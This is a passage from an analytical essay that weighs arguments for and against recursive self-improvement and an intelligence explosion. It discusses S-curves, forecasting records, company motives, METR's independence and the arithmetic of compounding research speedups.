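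The objection is much stronger against forecasts of a date, most of which do extend trends. Anthropic concedes that its exponential trends may turn out to be S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten, though it adds that it has not yet seen one flatten. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an S-curve looks much like an exponential early on. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another starts the same way but follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000. After five years they reach 32 and 31, a difference that noisy measurements would hide. After ten years they reach 1,024 and 506.

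Still, people who distrusted the trends have made poor predictions lately. Williams recalls a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI won gold in July 2025. He also thinks that a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, about the years up to 2026, has held up surprisingly well. This is a good reason to take trends seriously for a year or two ahead, but it doesn't help much in deciding where they will end.

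### Faith, marketing and motives

In *Maciej Cegłowski argues AI doomsday fears resemble a religion, not science*, Toohey writes that Cegłowski also thought the story of an AI apocalypse works more like a religion than a scientific prediction. Seymour prefers a commercial explanation. He borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who uses it for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. In his view, the claim that AI could kill everyone implies that it is extremely powerful, and so that investors should put a great deal of money into it. 不懂经也叔的Rust makes the narrower charge that Anthropic presented ordinary engineering automation to the market as recursive self-improvement. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) reacted similarly when OpenAI started using the abbreviation RSI, writing, "I think it's their new AGI."

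Companies surely benefit from sounding important. But neither bad motives nor sincerity settles whether a belief is true, and Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. His theory is also hard to test, since on his account a company is advertising whether it boasts about its AI or warns against it. Good had no product to sell, and Yudkowsky was making the argument long before there was an AI industry worth investing in. Williams points out that many people with no job at an AI company take the argument seriously, and that comparing its supporters to the fraudster Elizabeth Holmes ignores how well the technology works. Higgins defines "doomers" as people whose worry has gone "past the point of rational fear", which assumes their worry is irrational when he would have to show that it is.

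An author's motives matter when readers can't check the evidence themselves. Anyone can check whether a series of shrinking gains adds up to a finite total, so motives are irrelevant there. But nobody outside Anthropic can count its code or test its unreleased models, so readers should give the company's figures less weight when they benefit it, and more when they are inconvenient or an outsider has checked them.

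METR is the outsider in this case, but it may not be fully independent. Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing what could be the largest stock market listing ever. Salvaggio calls the resulting report "commissioned", which could mislead readers, since METR took no payment. But METR relies on AI companies for access to their models, so it might hesitate to offend them. It is somewhat reassuring that METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report, partly for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

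Some rationalists also doubt company data. In *wunan's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread about large productivity gains that Anthropic's staff had reported, one user writes, "I basically just don't believe it", and cites METR's early-2025 trial, in which programmers misjudged how much AI helped them.

### Three claims that can come apart

Williams makes three claims, about the automation of AI research, superintelligence and rapid change in the world, and people often accept or reject them as a package. But suppose someone gives the first claim a 60% chance, and each later claim a 60% chance if the one before it is true. The chance that all three are true is only about 22%. Evidence that hospitals adopt new technology slowly should lower that 22%, but not the 60% for the first claim.

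The world could also change a great deal without recursive self-improvement. Anthropic describes a future in which progress stalls and today's models spread. It notes that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, so that fixing them became harder than finding them. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, treats the speed of AI progress, the possibility of superintelligence and the spread of AI through the economy as separate disputes. This is the right approach, because Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about slow adoption and wrong about superintelligence.

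Williams also separates where AI is heading from how fast and how large the change will be. He sympathises with sceptics because extraordinary things rarely happen and claims about them need strong evidence. But he knows of no sceptical argument that settles the matter, and he thinks even the best ones show only that progress will be slower and more uneven than the rationalists expect, not that AI will stop taking over research or stop short of human ability.

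However, people can easily agree about direction while disagreeing about timing. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 would give a government very different advice from someone who expects it in 2070. Williams's more useful point is that sceptics who cannot rule out the fast version have to allow for it when they make decisions.

### Full automation does not guarantee an explosion

Some supporters think logic alone guarantees an intelligence explosion. The LessWrong wiki says that if a system can improve its own ability to improve, each step will yield "exponentially more improvements" than the last. This is false, because progress can slow down even when every model is better at improving AI than the one before, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

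More careful supporters don't promise an explosion. Forethought says the first systems to fully automate AI research "could potentially" create far better ones within months, and discusses what might prevent this. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* lists diminishing returns, the time needed to retrain models and the cost of experiments as possible obstacles. It finds none of them decisive and calls dramatically faster progress "a real possibility".

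Taking people out of the process might even weaken the loop. Burtsev's reproduction number depends partly on what he calls operational closure, the fraction of AI's potential contribution that survives testing and reaches the next model. Suppose the number would be 1.5 if everything survived. If people check the work efficiently and 80% gets through, the number is 1.2 and gains build on one another. If a fully automated process produces so many faulty results that only half gets through, the number is 0.75 and gains fade. Automation might instead raise the fraction by removing delays and human errors. A company would have to measure the fraction, because it can't be inferred from how many people remain.

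### A faster year does not prove that the loop can sustain itself

After METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, Linch wrote that companies "may soon see a future 4x speedup, then 8x". Linch also defines RSI as "autonomous runaway AI research acceleration" and says we are already in its early-to-middle stages. With that definition, evidence that AI helps researchers counts as evidence of a runaway process before anyone has shown that the process can sustain itself.

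After the pace of progress doubles once, it could double again, stay at the new level, or fall as the easier ideas run out. Linch considers a one-time jump and thinks it could still bring superhuman AI by 2028 or 2029. That forecast is the safer part of the argument because it doesn't depend on the loop sustaining itself.

Cotra is more careful and makes the fast forecast conditional on the acceleration compounding. By Cotra's own arithmetic, research labour would have to go six to nine times as fast to double the pace, 30 to 49 times as fast to quadruple it, and about 130 to 225 times as fast for an eightfold pace. These figures leave out the extra difficulty of finding new ideas, which would push them higher. Models may improve enough to deliver such gains, but the later doublings would be much harder than the first.

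Mowshowitz also relies on METR's failure to find a clear bottleneck, but METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had more than one plausible interpretation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that a growing role for AI in research does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement. METR's figures rose while Anthropic was using more computing power each year, so they cannot show how fast its models would improve if the company stopped adding chips and people.
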